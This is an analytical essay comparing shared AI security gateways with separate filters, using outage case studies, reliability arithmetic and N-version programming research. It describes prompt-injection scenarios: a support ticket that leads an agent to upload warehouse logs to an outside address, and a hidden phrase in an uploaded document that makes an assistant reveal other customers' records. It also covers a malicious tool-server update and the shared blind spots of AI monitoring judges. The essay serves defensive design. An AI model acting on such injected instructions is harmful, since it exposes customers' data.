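The paper measures governance and reliability, but not how many harmful outputs the gateway stops. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for data-loss prevention, and it lists further safety controls as work in progress. It also has no figures from before the gateway, such as the number of leaked keys, for comparison. PayPal's experience is good evidence that a large company can send its AI traffic through one gateway with little delay from the basic checks. It does not show whether the company's use of AI became safer, because a gateway applies its filters uniformly even if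 they are weak.

### Gateways between agents and their tools

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) makes a similar argument for the connection between AI agents and their tools. Employees can often connect an agent to a tool server (software that gives it access to an outside system) without an engineer's review. A product manager might connect one agent to email, customer support and the company's data warehouse. A customer could then write a support ticket asking the agent to upload the warehouse's logs to an outside address, and the agent might do it.

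Each step in this attack can look legitimate, because the agent may read tickets, query databases and send files every day. A filter on the ticket system or the database has only part of the evidence, but a gateway that handles all three steps can record them together. Even excellent separate filters could miss the connection unless they exchanged information, which is a stronger reason to share a gateway than convenience. A UTM appliance could similarly link a firewall record to an intrusion alert. However, Errico and colleagues treat recognising such an attack sequence while it is happening as an open research problem.

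A tool gateway also lets the organisation choose which tools to offer and when to update them. GitHub's official tool server offers more than 90 tools, including some that delete files, and few employees need them all. In September 2025, an update to an unofficial server for the email service Postmark began secretly copying every outgoing message to an attacker. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week, and people who automatically ran the latest version received the change without noticing. If the organisation sets the gateway to use only an approved version, its staff can examine an update before anyone uses it.

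Errico and colleagues write that users cannot bypass the controls in this arrangement, but that depends on another rule they propose, which forbids employees to run tool servers on their own computers without approval. The rule is needed because traffic to those servers can bypass the gateway.

They warn that the gateway can become a single point of failure. It also adds a step to every tool call and gathers configuration changes, key management and incident response in one critical component that needs its own staff. They recommend spare copies of the gateway, health checks and a clear decision about whether it should fail open or closed. They believe these drawbacks do not cancel out the security benefits, but they give no detailed measurements of the delay the extra step causes, so an organisation would have to measure it.

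Some developers want to combine model and tool gateways as well. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes agentgateway as open-source software that handles model calls, tool calls, messages between agents and ordinary web traffic together. The aim is to save organisations from running a separate system for each. PayPal runs a separate tool gateway but is working on bringing tool calls to the same entry point as model calls.

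### Old reasons and new ones

Several reasons for buying a UTM appliance also apply to a single AI gateway. Administrators can manage the rules in one console, update a defence once and apply the same policy to everyone. Uniform rules may matter more for AI, because applications that connect directly to different providers may share no checkpoint.

Provider keys, spending limits and the ability to switch models are mostly new reasons to use a gateway. A UTM appliance did not need a secret key for each website employees visited, and websites did not usually charge the company per request. InfoQ cites a report of an organisation that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month after failing to set limits on employees' licences. A gateway could have prevented this only if the employees' requests passed through it. Switching models matters because a provider may raise its prices or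 fall behind a competitor within months. A gateway that translates between formats lets the company change provider without rewriting its applications.

These newer benefits also encourage teams to use the gateway. At PayPal, developers can use approved models from several providers without getting a key from each one. That helps the organisation bring more of its traffic under its rules, but the savings and convenience are not evidence of protection, because a gateway can control spending and switch models with every safety filter turned off.

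The organisations that gain most also differ. Small firms gained most from UTM appliances, but the benefit of a shared AI gateway grows with the number of applications that would otherwise need their own checks. A firm with a single AI application already has one place to put its rules, and InfoQ's architects accept that filters inside the application may be enough when an organisation has only a few teams or models.

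The architects do not settle which rules belong in the gateway and which in the application, even for large organisations. An agent might send a correctly formatted, authorised request to refund the wrong customer. The gateway can check that the agent is allowed to issue refunds, but the record of who bought what may exist only in the application.

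## The case for keeping the filters separate

The refund example gives one reason to keep some checks outside the gateway. Supporters of separate filters would move most checks into their own components, with their own settings and preferably from different makers, because adding layers of defence improves protection much only if the layers fail for different reasons. The filters in a shared gateway may depend on the same decoder, settings and administrator, and a fault in any of these can defeat every filter at once.

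Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety measures that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the ten would be no better than one. Dung and Mai were writing about ways to make AI models themselves safe, but the arithmetic is the same for filters. Few organisations do this calculation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layered defences, but no one says how much protection each layer adds.

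A shared gateway can concentrate four things: availability (whether requests get through), detection (whether the filters catch harmful requests), credentials (provider keys and other secrets that a thief could take), and control over the rules (the power to change what the filters block). Separating the filters helps with some of these more than others. The calculations for them use illustrative round figures, not measurements of real products.

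### Outages

Suppose a company puts four filters in a row, each in its own box, and every request has to pass all four. Each box works 99.9% of the time, and their breakdowns are unrelated. All four are working at once for

0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996

of the time, or 99.6%. The other 0.4% comes to about 35 hours a year. One gateway that ran all four filters and worked 99.9% of the time would be down for about nine hours.

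Separate boxes in a chain are therefore no safer from outages, and probably less safe, because a failure in any one of them can stop everything that passes through the chain. A shared gateway may be less reliable than a box with one job, since its filters can bring each other down, as the antivirus scanner did on Juniper's appliance. But the gateway's availability would have to fall to 99.6% before the chain matched it. This calculation also assumes that the filters fail closed, meaning that they block traffic when they stop working.

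Another kind of separation is to give each application its own gateway. If a hundred applications share one gateway that works 99.9% of the time, each loses about 8.8 hours a year, or 876 application-hours in all. A hundred equally reliable gateways, one per application, would have the same expected total, but the timing would differ. When the shared gateway fails, all hundred applications stop together. With separate gateways, at least one application is down about 9.5% of the time while the others keep running, and all hundred would almost never stop at once unless something else connected them, such as a common cloud provider.

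Losing every assistant at once is usually worse than losing them at different times. An insurer can manage without its claims assistant for a morning if staff can use another one, but not if every assistant is down. But a central team may repair one gateway faster than a hundred small teams can repair theirs.

### Missed requests

The case for separation is stronger on detection. Suppose four filters each miss 20% of harmful requests, and any one of them can block a request. A harmful request gets through only if all four miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of harmful requests get through.

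Now suppose all four rely on one decoder, and there is a way of encoding text that it can't unpack. The filters then see only gibberish and let it pass. Let this happen with 2% of harmful requests, and keep each filter's overall miss rate at 20%. The share that gets past all the filters is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ

where *c* is the share of harmful requests for which the common cause defeats every filter, *k* is the number of filters, and *q* is each filter's miss rate on the remaining requests. For each filter still to miss 20% overall, *q* has to be about 0.184. The joint miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184⁴, or about 2.1%. That is 211 requests in 10,000, thirteen times as many as before, although a test of any single filter would give the same result in both cases.

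Adding more filters barely helps, because the joint rate cannot fall below *c*. Better filters don't help much either:

| Each filter misses | Common cause defeats all four in | All four miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% of cases | 0.16% |
| 20% | 2% of cases | 2.1% |
| 10% | 2% of cases | 2.0% |
| 20% | 1% of cases | 1.1% |

Halving every filter's miss rate hardly changes the chance that they all miss, while halving the probability of a common-cause failure almost halves it. Dung and Mai draw a similar conclusion about AI safety research. They would often favour a method that fails differently from the others over one that fails less often but at the same time as them.

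In practice, AI filters' misses overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and found that both missed the same 5.2%. If their misses were independent, that figure would be about 1.1%. A judge combined with a layer of fixed rules came close to the rate expected under independence.

Independence is not the best possible result. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that in any layered defence each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. They give a formula for two intrusion detectors, A and B:

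P(both miss) = *Q*_A × *Q*_B + covariance

*Q*_A and *Q*_B are the detectors' average miss rates. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose half of all harmful requests are in plain words and half are disguised, and that within each type the two filters' misses are unrelated. Filter A misses 5% of the plain requests and 35% of the disguised ones, an average of 20%. If filter B has the same miss rates, 6.25% of harmful requests get past both filters. If B instead misses 35% of the plain requests and 5% of the disguised ones, only 1.75% get past both. If the filters' misses were independent across all harmful requests, the figure would be 4%. A buyer who chose the two filters with the best average scores could therefore end up with a poor pair, so Littlewood and Strigini want testers to report results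 for each category of attack.

This argument supports using different filters, but it does not by itself require separate boxes. One gateway can run a pattern matcher for card numbers beside a language model that judges meaning, as IBM's OneShield does with its various detectors. A shared box does add causes outside the detectors that can make several fail together, such as a fault in the decoder or, as on Fortinet's appliances, an exemption that applies to more than one filter. Separate boxes don't guarantee different filters either, because two vendors may build their products on the same classifier model and so sell the customer the same blind spots.

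More filters also block more legitimate work. If four filters each wrongly block 0.5% of good requests, and any one can block, independent errors add up to

1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 2%

of good requests. Out of 100,000 good requests a day, the company would wrongly block about 2,000 instead of 500. Independence makes this worse, since four filters that erred on exactly the same requests would still block only 0.5%. The company could require two filters to agree before blocking anything. With independent errors, that would cut the wrongful blocks to about 15 in 100,000, but the share of harmful requests that got through would rise from 0.16% to 2.7%.

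### Whether separate development produces separate failures

A company that buys filters from different makers assumes that they will make different mistakes. Software engineers once made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

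Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out a shared mistake. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

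Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computer arithmetic has limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain the shared mistakes.

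Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was small, that the testing was inadequate and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that they could find no evidence that the UCLA work had tested whether versions fail independently. By then, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested the independence assumption on a different set of 20 programs and had also rejected it.

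The critics were right that the process matters. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that in the NASA experiment, having three programs vote reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only four compared with a single program. In a later experiment with tighter control of the specification and more testing, the factor was about thirteen. Bishop also suggests that the anti-missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition is hidden whenever another is true. Mistakes therefore show up only on certain inputs, which are the same for every program.

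More generally, separate programs will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others for all of them. The same applies to safety filters, because a harmful request in a rare language or an obscure code is likely to be hard for most filters.

AI coding tools have the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases out of a million, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs had drawn the wrong kind of circle around three points. Still, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which majority votes among five AI-written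 programs achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

Separate development therefore helps, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence of some gain in reliability, but no agreement on its size and no support for assuming that failures are independent.

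A company can at least measure how far its own filters overlap by running them all on the same harmful requests and counting those that every filter misses. With 1,000 test requests, the two cases in the detection sum would give about 2 and about 21 joint misses, a difference that is easy to detect. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for life-critical software, because the failures are so rare. Filters fail often enough to test, but the test will reveal a common cause only if the requests include examples of it, and a company that has never thought of a particular encoding won't have put it in the test set.

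### Monoculture

The argument from monoculture applies the same reasoning to many organisations at once. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists warned about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States, by IDC's count. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because the next computer was likely to run the same software. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but if they share a flaw, an attack on that flaw will defeat every machine it can reach. They recommended using more than one kind of system, as a farmer plants more than one crop.

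The report's publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's monopoly during the American antitrust case, but it said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently. The report provoked heated debate. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) pressed the comparison with nature, where the richest ecosystems are the most diverse.

If thousands of companies use the same gateway product, a wording that gets past its filter at one company will probably work at the others. An attacker can buy the product, practise on it in private and then use what works against all of them. If companies used different products, that would limit the damage to society, but it would help each company less, because an attacker would still need to defeat only one filter to get through. To benefit directly, a company has to run different filters on the same traffic and accept the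 extra false alarms and outages.

### Credentials and control over the rules

The calculation for stolen keys resembles the one for outages. Suppose forty applications each have their own gateway with its own provider key, and each gateway has a 1% chance of a break-in during the year. The company would lose an average of 0.4 keys a year. If one gateway with the same 1% risk holds all forty keys, the average loss is the same. But with separate gateways the company has a 33% chance of at least one theft, usually of a single key, while with the shared one it has a 1% chance of losing all forty. Assuming equal risk favours the separate gateways, since a company can guard one gateway more carefully than forty.

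Separation helps only if the keys differ. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that breaking into a group of servers takes many times the effort of breaking into one if the attacker has to guess a different password for each, but hardly any more if the attacker finds a flaw common to all of them. Sometimes corrupting a single server subverts the whole group, so each extra server gives the attacker another way in. The same is true of forty applications that each store a copy of the same master key.

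The most serious concentration of risk in a shared gateway may be control over its rules, because anyone who can edit them can weaken every check with one change, by mistake or on purpose. If different people run the filters, a careless edit or stolen password affects only one filter.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a stricter division for AI agents that manage cloud systems. When an agent proposes a change, a panel of AI validators votes on it. The validators have read-only access to the relevant data, and the panel must include different kinds of model. A separate gate makes the change only after verifying their signed votes, so an attacker who takes over one validator controls only that validator's vote. In tests on 500 invented scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel's median delay was between 1.5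 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk, which might be acceptable for a firewall change but would frustrate a chatbot user. The gate remains a single point of failure, and He and Yu assume that it is secure.

### The reply

Defenders of a single gateway answer that separate filters leave gaps, apply inconsistent rules and give the company more components to patch. Gaps can cancel the gain in detection from separating the filters. Suppose the separate filters are independent, but 3% of harmful requests go to an application whose team never installed any. All of those get through, along with 0.16% of the rest, for a total of about 3.2%, compared with 2.1% for four filters in a shared gateway with a common weakness. A gap has the same effect in the formula as a common cause, because it sets a minimum that good filters elsewhere cannot reduce. In practice the result could be worse,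 since attackers look for the unprotected application.

The comparison depends on whether more harmful requests meet no filter or defeat every filter at once. An organisation with a few well-run applications can probably keep the gaps in coverage small, but one with hundreds of teams probably needs some of the central oversight that a gateway provides to do so.

More components need more patching, and a company that falls behind on patching one of them gives attackers another way in. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds parts that can fail.

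Inconsistent rules cause trouble even when each filter is right by its own standards. One filter might mask a customer's account number before another can check whether the caller is entitled to see that account. Bishop describes the same difficulty in railway signalling. When two trains approach a junction, it is safe to stop either one and let the other pass, but separately written programs have to choose the same train. Engineers solve this by making the programs compare results at agreed points. However, the programs then share a design decision at each point, which may remove some of the differences that made separate programs worth having.

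## The case for one policy enforced by separate gateways

An organisation can try to fix both inconsistent rules and shared outages by writing its policy once and enforcing it in several gateways. Rules are inconsistent mostly because they have many authors, and outages are shared mostly because everyone depends on one machine or service. An insurer might run one gateway for its customer chatbot, one for claims staff and one for software developers, each with its own servers and provider keys. If the developers' gateway runs out of memory, customers can still use the chatbot. New applications connect to one of the three, which narrows the gaps that separate filters leave.

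This arrangement does little to improve detection, because all three gateways run the same filters. Its main benefit is that a failure affects less of the system.

### Why copies fail together

Even that benefit disappears if all the copies load the same bad file at once. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report on such a failure. Google uses a separate checker and database in each region to check whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within its quota. In June 2025 a new policy entry with blank fields reached one set of tables. The databases copied it worldwide within seconds, and the checkers in every region crashed when they read it.

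Google had released the faulty code region by region two weeks earlier. But the code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none was during that release, so the release never tested it. Google did not stage the data that the code read. It has since promised to release such data in increments, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants every region to match almost instantly.

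Separate gateways protect against a bad change only while some of them are still running the old version. During a release, the company therefore does not quite have one policy, and one gateway may let through a request that another blocks.

### Cloudflare's staged releases

Before its two large outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare released new software in stages but did not do the same for changes to settings. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new version of its software went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers and then to a growing share of everyone else, while a changed setting reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare valued that speed because it constantly updated its defences to stay ahead of attackers, but both outages began with a setting that went everywhere at once.

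Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it in steps. The team responsible for a service decides beforehand which measurements would indicate failure, how long to wait between steps and what to do if a step goes wrong. If the measurements worsen, the system automatically restores the old configuration. Teams can package any kind of setting, including large data files like the one that triggered the November outage and single on/off switches like the one that triggered the December outage.

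Cloudflare has also begun to divide its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. It started with Workers, the system that runs customers' programs on its network. One copy serves only free customers and receives each change first, while the most critical groups get changes later and more slowly. In one seven-day period, the release process ran more than 50 times. Cloudflare expects a change that breaks Workers to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the release process reverses it. A company with its own AI gateways could similarly send changes first to an internal tool that people can do without for an hour.

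Cloudflare's third repair was to build backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, which more than 200 people practised using on 7 April 2026. During both outages, its engineers had lost time because the tools they needed were behind the company's own security products. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings in November, because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that was down. An AI gateway can cause the same problem if the engineers who repair it depend on a coding assistant that reaches its model through that gateway.

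Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since the engineers designed it with those two faults in mind, but the company is judging its own repairs.

An outage during the programme gives some independent evidence on containment. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated job, meant to replace a risky manual task, that was supposed to fetch a list of customers' address blocks awaiting deletion. Its query left out a value, so the database returned every customer's block and the job began deleting them all. Because it worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later.

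The slow pace saved the other three-quarters, although no health check had stopped the job. Repair was much slower because the job had altered the main record of customers' addresses, so engineers could not simply switch back to an earlier version. The whole incident lasted just over six hours. Tuber and Trumic plan a circuit breaker that would halt any change that spreads too fast or too widely. A comparable breaker in an AI gateway could stop a policy release if the share of blocked requests suddenly jumped or fell.

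### PayPal's bundles and observation mode

PayPal's gateway has a more formal process for changing rules, though it contains faults differently. One service collects the rules, the access data and a snapshot of the company's reporting lines into a numbered bundle. Each copy of the gateway regularly checks for a newer bundle and loads any it finds. Administrators can see the version they saved and the version the gateway is enforcing, so they know whether a change has taken effect.

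New budget rules first run in what Sasidharan and colleagues call shadow mode, in which the gateway calculates how much of each limit people have used, based on real traffic, but blocks nobody. Enforcing a new budget immediately could lock out hundreds of developers at once, because it also counts earlier spending. Administrators can also test a draft rule against current spending before saving it, or pilot it with a few small groups of staff until a set date.

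Some changes need a second person's approval. When a business unit's administrator proposes a new spending cap, the proposal normally waits in a queue for a platform administrator, and nobody may approve their own request. The approval can be tied to the exact edit the reviewer saw, so the system detects any later alteration.

These controls cover less than an organisation worried about harmful requests would want. The approval queue is for business units' spending caps, and the platform can approve some of those automatically. Shadow mode applies to budgets and pilots, not to the filters that look for confidential data. Every copy of the gateway loads the newest bundle, so a bundle that loads correctly but contains a wrong rule will reach them all. PayPal limits the damage mainly by restricting which people a new rule applies to, whereas Cloudflare also restricts which machines receive it.

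Observation and staging also catch different faults. In observation mode, staff can read the log to see whether a rule would block too many legitimate requests. But the filter still has to evaluate the rule, so a rule that crashes the filter will crash it in this mode too. Turning on a new rule everywhere in observation mode therefore does not protect an organisation from a crash.

### The price of waiting

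Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for routing and protecting web traffic, shows how much time it can take to release changes in stages. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) reports that customers' changes used to reach the whole network in five to ten minutes. After two outages in October 2025, Microsoft added stages and longer waits, which raised the time to about 45 minutes. Updates to its shared attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses wait for more than 12 hours.

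Owners of network appliances have long faced the same choice. Palo Alto Networks' *Best Practices for Applications and Threats Content Updates* separates organisations that put the latest signatures first from those that cannot tolerate downtime. The second group can hold back updates that let the firewall recognise new applications, but the company's *Best Practices for Content Updates* warns that this also delays protection against new threats. *Content update schedule is not following best practices*, by Indeni, a company that checks firewall settings, gives waiting times of less than six hours for the first group and 24 to 48 hours for the second.

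Cloudflare's web application firewall screens requests to customers' websites. According to Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview*, a new rule normally only records matches for a week before it starts blocking. Emergency rules can skip that week. On 30 April 2026, a rule against a flaw that gave attackers control of web-hosting servers went straight to blocking, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026).

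The fast channel is not always safe to use, even in an emergency. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an emergency release of 18 November 2026 whose rules at first only recorded traffic, because they might have caught legitimate requests. For several flaws disclosed in May 2026, Cloudflare did not issue a rule covering all customers, because one could have broken their applications.

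Urgency also tempts people to send minor changes through the fast channel. The December 2025 outage happened while Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare was gradually rolling out the main change, which let the firewall inspect longer requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the longer requests, so engineers turned it off with a switch that acted on the whole network in seconds (Cloudflare, 2025), and using that switch caused the outage.

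### A new attack that needs a rule everywhere

Suppose a company has 100 AI applications behind several gateways. At noon its security staff learn that a phrase hidden in an uploaded document makes an assistant reveal other customers' records. They write a rule to block the phrase. They can send the rule to every application at once, or to 2 applications at noon, 10 by 12:15, 40 by 12:30 and all 100 by 12:45.

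The staged release leaves 98 applications unprotected for the first quarter of an hour, 90 for the second and 60 for the third:

15 × (98 + 90 + 60) = 3,720 application-minutes, or 62 application-hours

If the rule is faulty and blocks every request, and staff need ten minutes to notice and withdraw it, an immediate release causes 100 × 10 = 1,000 application-minutes of lost service. The staged release causes 2 × 10 = 20, which is 980 fewer.

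Let *p* be the chance that the rule is faulty, *D* the cost of one application-minute of lost service, and *H* the cost of one application-minute without the new protection. Staging is worth the wait if

*p* × 980 × *D* > (1 − *p*) × 3,720 × *H*

If one rule in fifty is faulty, staging is worthwhile only if a minute of lost service does at least about 190 times as much harm as a minute without the rule. That is easy to believe for a routine rule against a rare attack. It probably isn't true if attackers are already using the phrase and each success exposes customers' records, and in that case the company should release the rule everywhere at once. The calculation slightly understates the case for staging, because losing all 100 applications together does more harm than losing them one at a time.

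Shorter waits would help only if the staff also found faults sooner. If they moved to the next stage every three minutes but still took ten to notice a problem, the bad rule would reach every application before anyone withdrew it. Microsoft has worked on detection for this reason, and Tiwari and colleagues say that Azure Front Door can now detect a fault caused by incompatible settings within ten seconds at each stage. With detection that fast, the staff could wait one minute between stages, and the unprotected time would fall from 62 application-hours to about four.

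Cloudflare's staged rollouts begin with the customers who can best tolerate a failure. If the company used the same order, its least important tools would get the new rule first, and the assistant with access to customers' records would be exposed the longest. For an urgent block, it may be better to start with the applications that attackers most want to reach, despite the risk that a faulty rule would stop those applications from working.

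The staff could also split the rule. A narrow version that matches only the exact phrase is unlikely to block legitimate requests, so they could send it everywhere immediately. A broader version, meant to catch rewordings, could go through observation mode and the stages. Attackers may reword the phrase before the broader version arrives, but the company would have stopped the simplest copies of the attack.

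### What stays concentrated

A staged release stops a bad change only if someone or something detects the fault. According to Tiwari and colleagues, incompatible settings passed every health check on Azure Front Door on 29 October 2025 because the crash came later, during a clean-up task. By then the settings had reached the whole network. The completed release had also overwritten the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies, so that copy contained the fault too.

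Microsoft has since moved some of its own critical services to an independent set of servers that runs on day-old configuration. It also planned to run an isolated process, called the Food Taster, on every server. This process would load each new configuration before the processes that carry customers' traffic do, so a crash would affect only the Food Taster.

Neither measure would do much about a wrong rule that doesn't crash the AI filter. Azure's health checks measure errors and delays. If someone mistypes a threshold so that a prompt filter allows everything, the gateway produces no errors and users notice nothing, so the change passes every stage. To catch it, the company would have to send requests known to be harmful or harmless through each updated gateway and compare the results with the old policy's. This would find only the mistakes that the test requests cover.

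The policy also remains under the control of a few people, however many gateways enforce it. PayPal's rule against self-approval would stop one careless or dishonest administrator, at least for the changes it covers. But people can bypass such controls. In the earlier of Microsoft's two outages, the protection system blocked a bad configuration, but engineers then bypassed the system while cleaning up by hand. Tiwari and colleagues say that clean-up work must now pass through the same stages as any other change.

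Cloudflare, however, deliberately gave more people emergency access, which it had limited to a handful, because too few could act during the outages. Each additional person with this access makes a quick repair more likely, but also adds an account worth stealing.

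## Whether one gateway makes outages worse

Organisations rarely publish how often their security devices fail. *Demystifying the Dark Side of the Middle* (Potharaju and Jain, 2013) is an exception, reporting on the failures of more than 2,000 devices at a large service provider with over ten data centres. Its records run from July 2010 to July 2012 and cover firewalls, intrusion-prevention devices, load balancers (which spread requests across servers) and VPN devices for secure remote access.

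The provider's monitoring systems had logged 1.96 million events. Potharaju and Jain removed duplicates, planned maintenance and repeated alarms from devices already under repair. They kept only the events in which traffic fell or a device handled it wrongly, about 69,000, and used engineers' repair notes to find the causes. These devices made up 11% of the network equipment but contributed to 43% of the provider's most serious incidents, according to a separate four-year record.

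Most failures were partial, with devices dropping in and out of contact, usually because of faulty links, ports or cables. These connection errors were the most common problem for all four device types, followed by hardware faults in all but the VPN devices. Wrong settings and overload caused a minority of the failures, and about 70% of the wrong settings were bad rules. Most faults lasted minutes or a few hours, but partial ones could be hard to trace. Engineers once took three weeks to trace some customers' slow file transfers to a bug that stopped some firewalls from recognising large flows of data.

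The provider usually installed the devices in pairs, with one on standby. Potharaju and Jain checked how often the standby also failed before the first device was working again:

| Device | Share that failed, 2010–11 | Share that failed, 2011–12 | Failures in which the standby was also down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | 19% | 13% | 33% |
| Intrusion prevention | 23% | 18% | 1% |
| VPN | 7% | 12% | 0% |
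| Load balancer | 31% | 19% | Measured by traffic instead |

During a load balancer's failure, the median pair still carried 92% of its earlier traffic, compared with 55% for the failed device alone.

Chance can't explain the 33% for firewalls. Firewalls that failed did so about twice a year on average, so even if every repair had taken a week, the standby would have failed independently during that week only about 4% of the time. Some pairs failed together because engineers had copied a faulty configuration file from one device to the other, or because both devices had expired certificates. In other cases the standby was already broken or ran an incompatible software version.

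Each device did mainly one job, so the study can't show whether combining jobs makes a device fail more often. It does give realistic figures for a chain of separate devices. If failures were unrelated, a site that sent its traffic through one firewall and then one intrusion-prevention device had a 38% chance in 2010–11 that at least one of them would fail:

1 − 0.81 × 0.77 ≈ 0.38

An appliance that combined the two functions would stop traffic as often as the chain only if it were about twice as likely to fail as a firewall alone. Bundling also removes some of the cables and ports that caused many of the faults. But when the combined appliance fails, the site loses both functions.

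Cables matter less to a company that rents an AI gateway as a cloud service, but copied settings are still a problem because copies of a gateway share a policy. Potharaju and Jain warned that moving the work of such devices to the cloud could make the problem worse, because failures were also common in data centres and standbys did not always help.

### How a bot filter stopped healthy traffic

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025 it stopped delivering most of its core traffic, in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

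Requests to websites that use Cloudflare pass through a shared proxy, whose modules apply firewall rules, protection against floods of traffic and other services. One module, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that a request came from a bot. Website owners can use this score to block bots. The model reads a file of "features", the traits of a request it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

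The trouble began at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the permissions in a database. They wanted to control each user's access more precisely, so that one user's bad query would not affect the others. The change also let users see previously hidden details of underlying tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, so the file filled up with duplicate rows.

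The module could handle at most 200 features, a limit that let the proxy reserve memory in advance. Only about 60 were in use before the new file exceeded the limit. The code that loaded the file did not handle the error, so the proxy crashed and returned error pages for traffic that depended on the module. An older version of the proxy, which still served some customers, kept running but gave wrong bot scores. Measurements by the outside monitoring company ThousandEyes fit this account, because the error pages lacked the bot-check components that the proxy adds when it loads the file successfully.

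The first errors reached customers' websites at 11:28. Engineers took about two hours to identify the file as the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. Only part of the database system had received the new permissions, so the file, which was regenerated every five minutes, could come out good or bad each time. The pattern looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's network, happened to go down at the same time.

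The engineers stopped releasing new files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had restored an earlier version, and core traffic was largely flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later said the main disruption lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but the times in its original account suggest about three hours.

The fault disrupted services including ChatGPT and Claude, although it was in the network in front of them and not in the models. A company that subscribed to both in case one went down could have lost both at once.

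This outage is the closest known case to the failure that critics of a single AI gateway fear. A machine-learning filter inside a shared inline proxy stopped traffic, even though the websites behind it were working and the requests were sound. The filter failed before it could score the requests, so the problem was not a misjudgment. An AI gateway that runs a prompt classifier in the same program as its access checks, and loads new rules every few minutes, could fail in the same way.

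Bundling caused only part of the damage. Any inline filter can block its own traffic when it fails, and a stand-alone bot filter from the same company might have loaded the same bad file everywhere at once. But the shared proxy spread the fault to products unrelated to bots. It carried requests to Workers KV, a storage service, and to Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before letting them into a company's internal applications. New logins through Access failed, although people already logged in could keep working. Cloudflare's email filter also detected spam less accurately, because it lost access to a source of information about suspicious senders.

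At about 13:05, engineers let the storage and login services bypass the failing proxy. Errors fell more than an hour before anyone repaired the feature file. If the bot filter had run outside the proxy, its failure would probably not have affected those two services.

During the recovery, tools that automatically collected details of each error used so much processing power that they slowed the traffic that got through. Once the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard where customers change their settings, and the dashboard did not fully recover until about 15:30.

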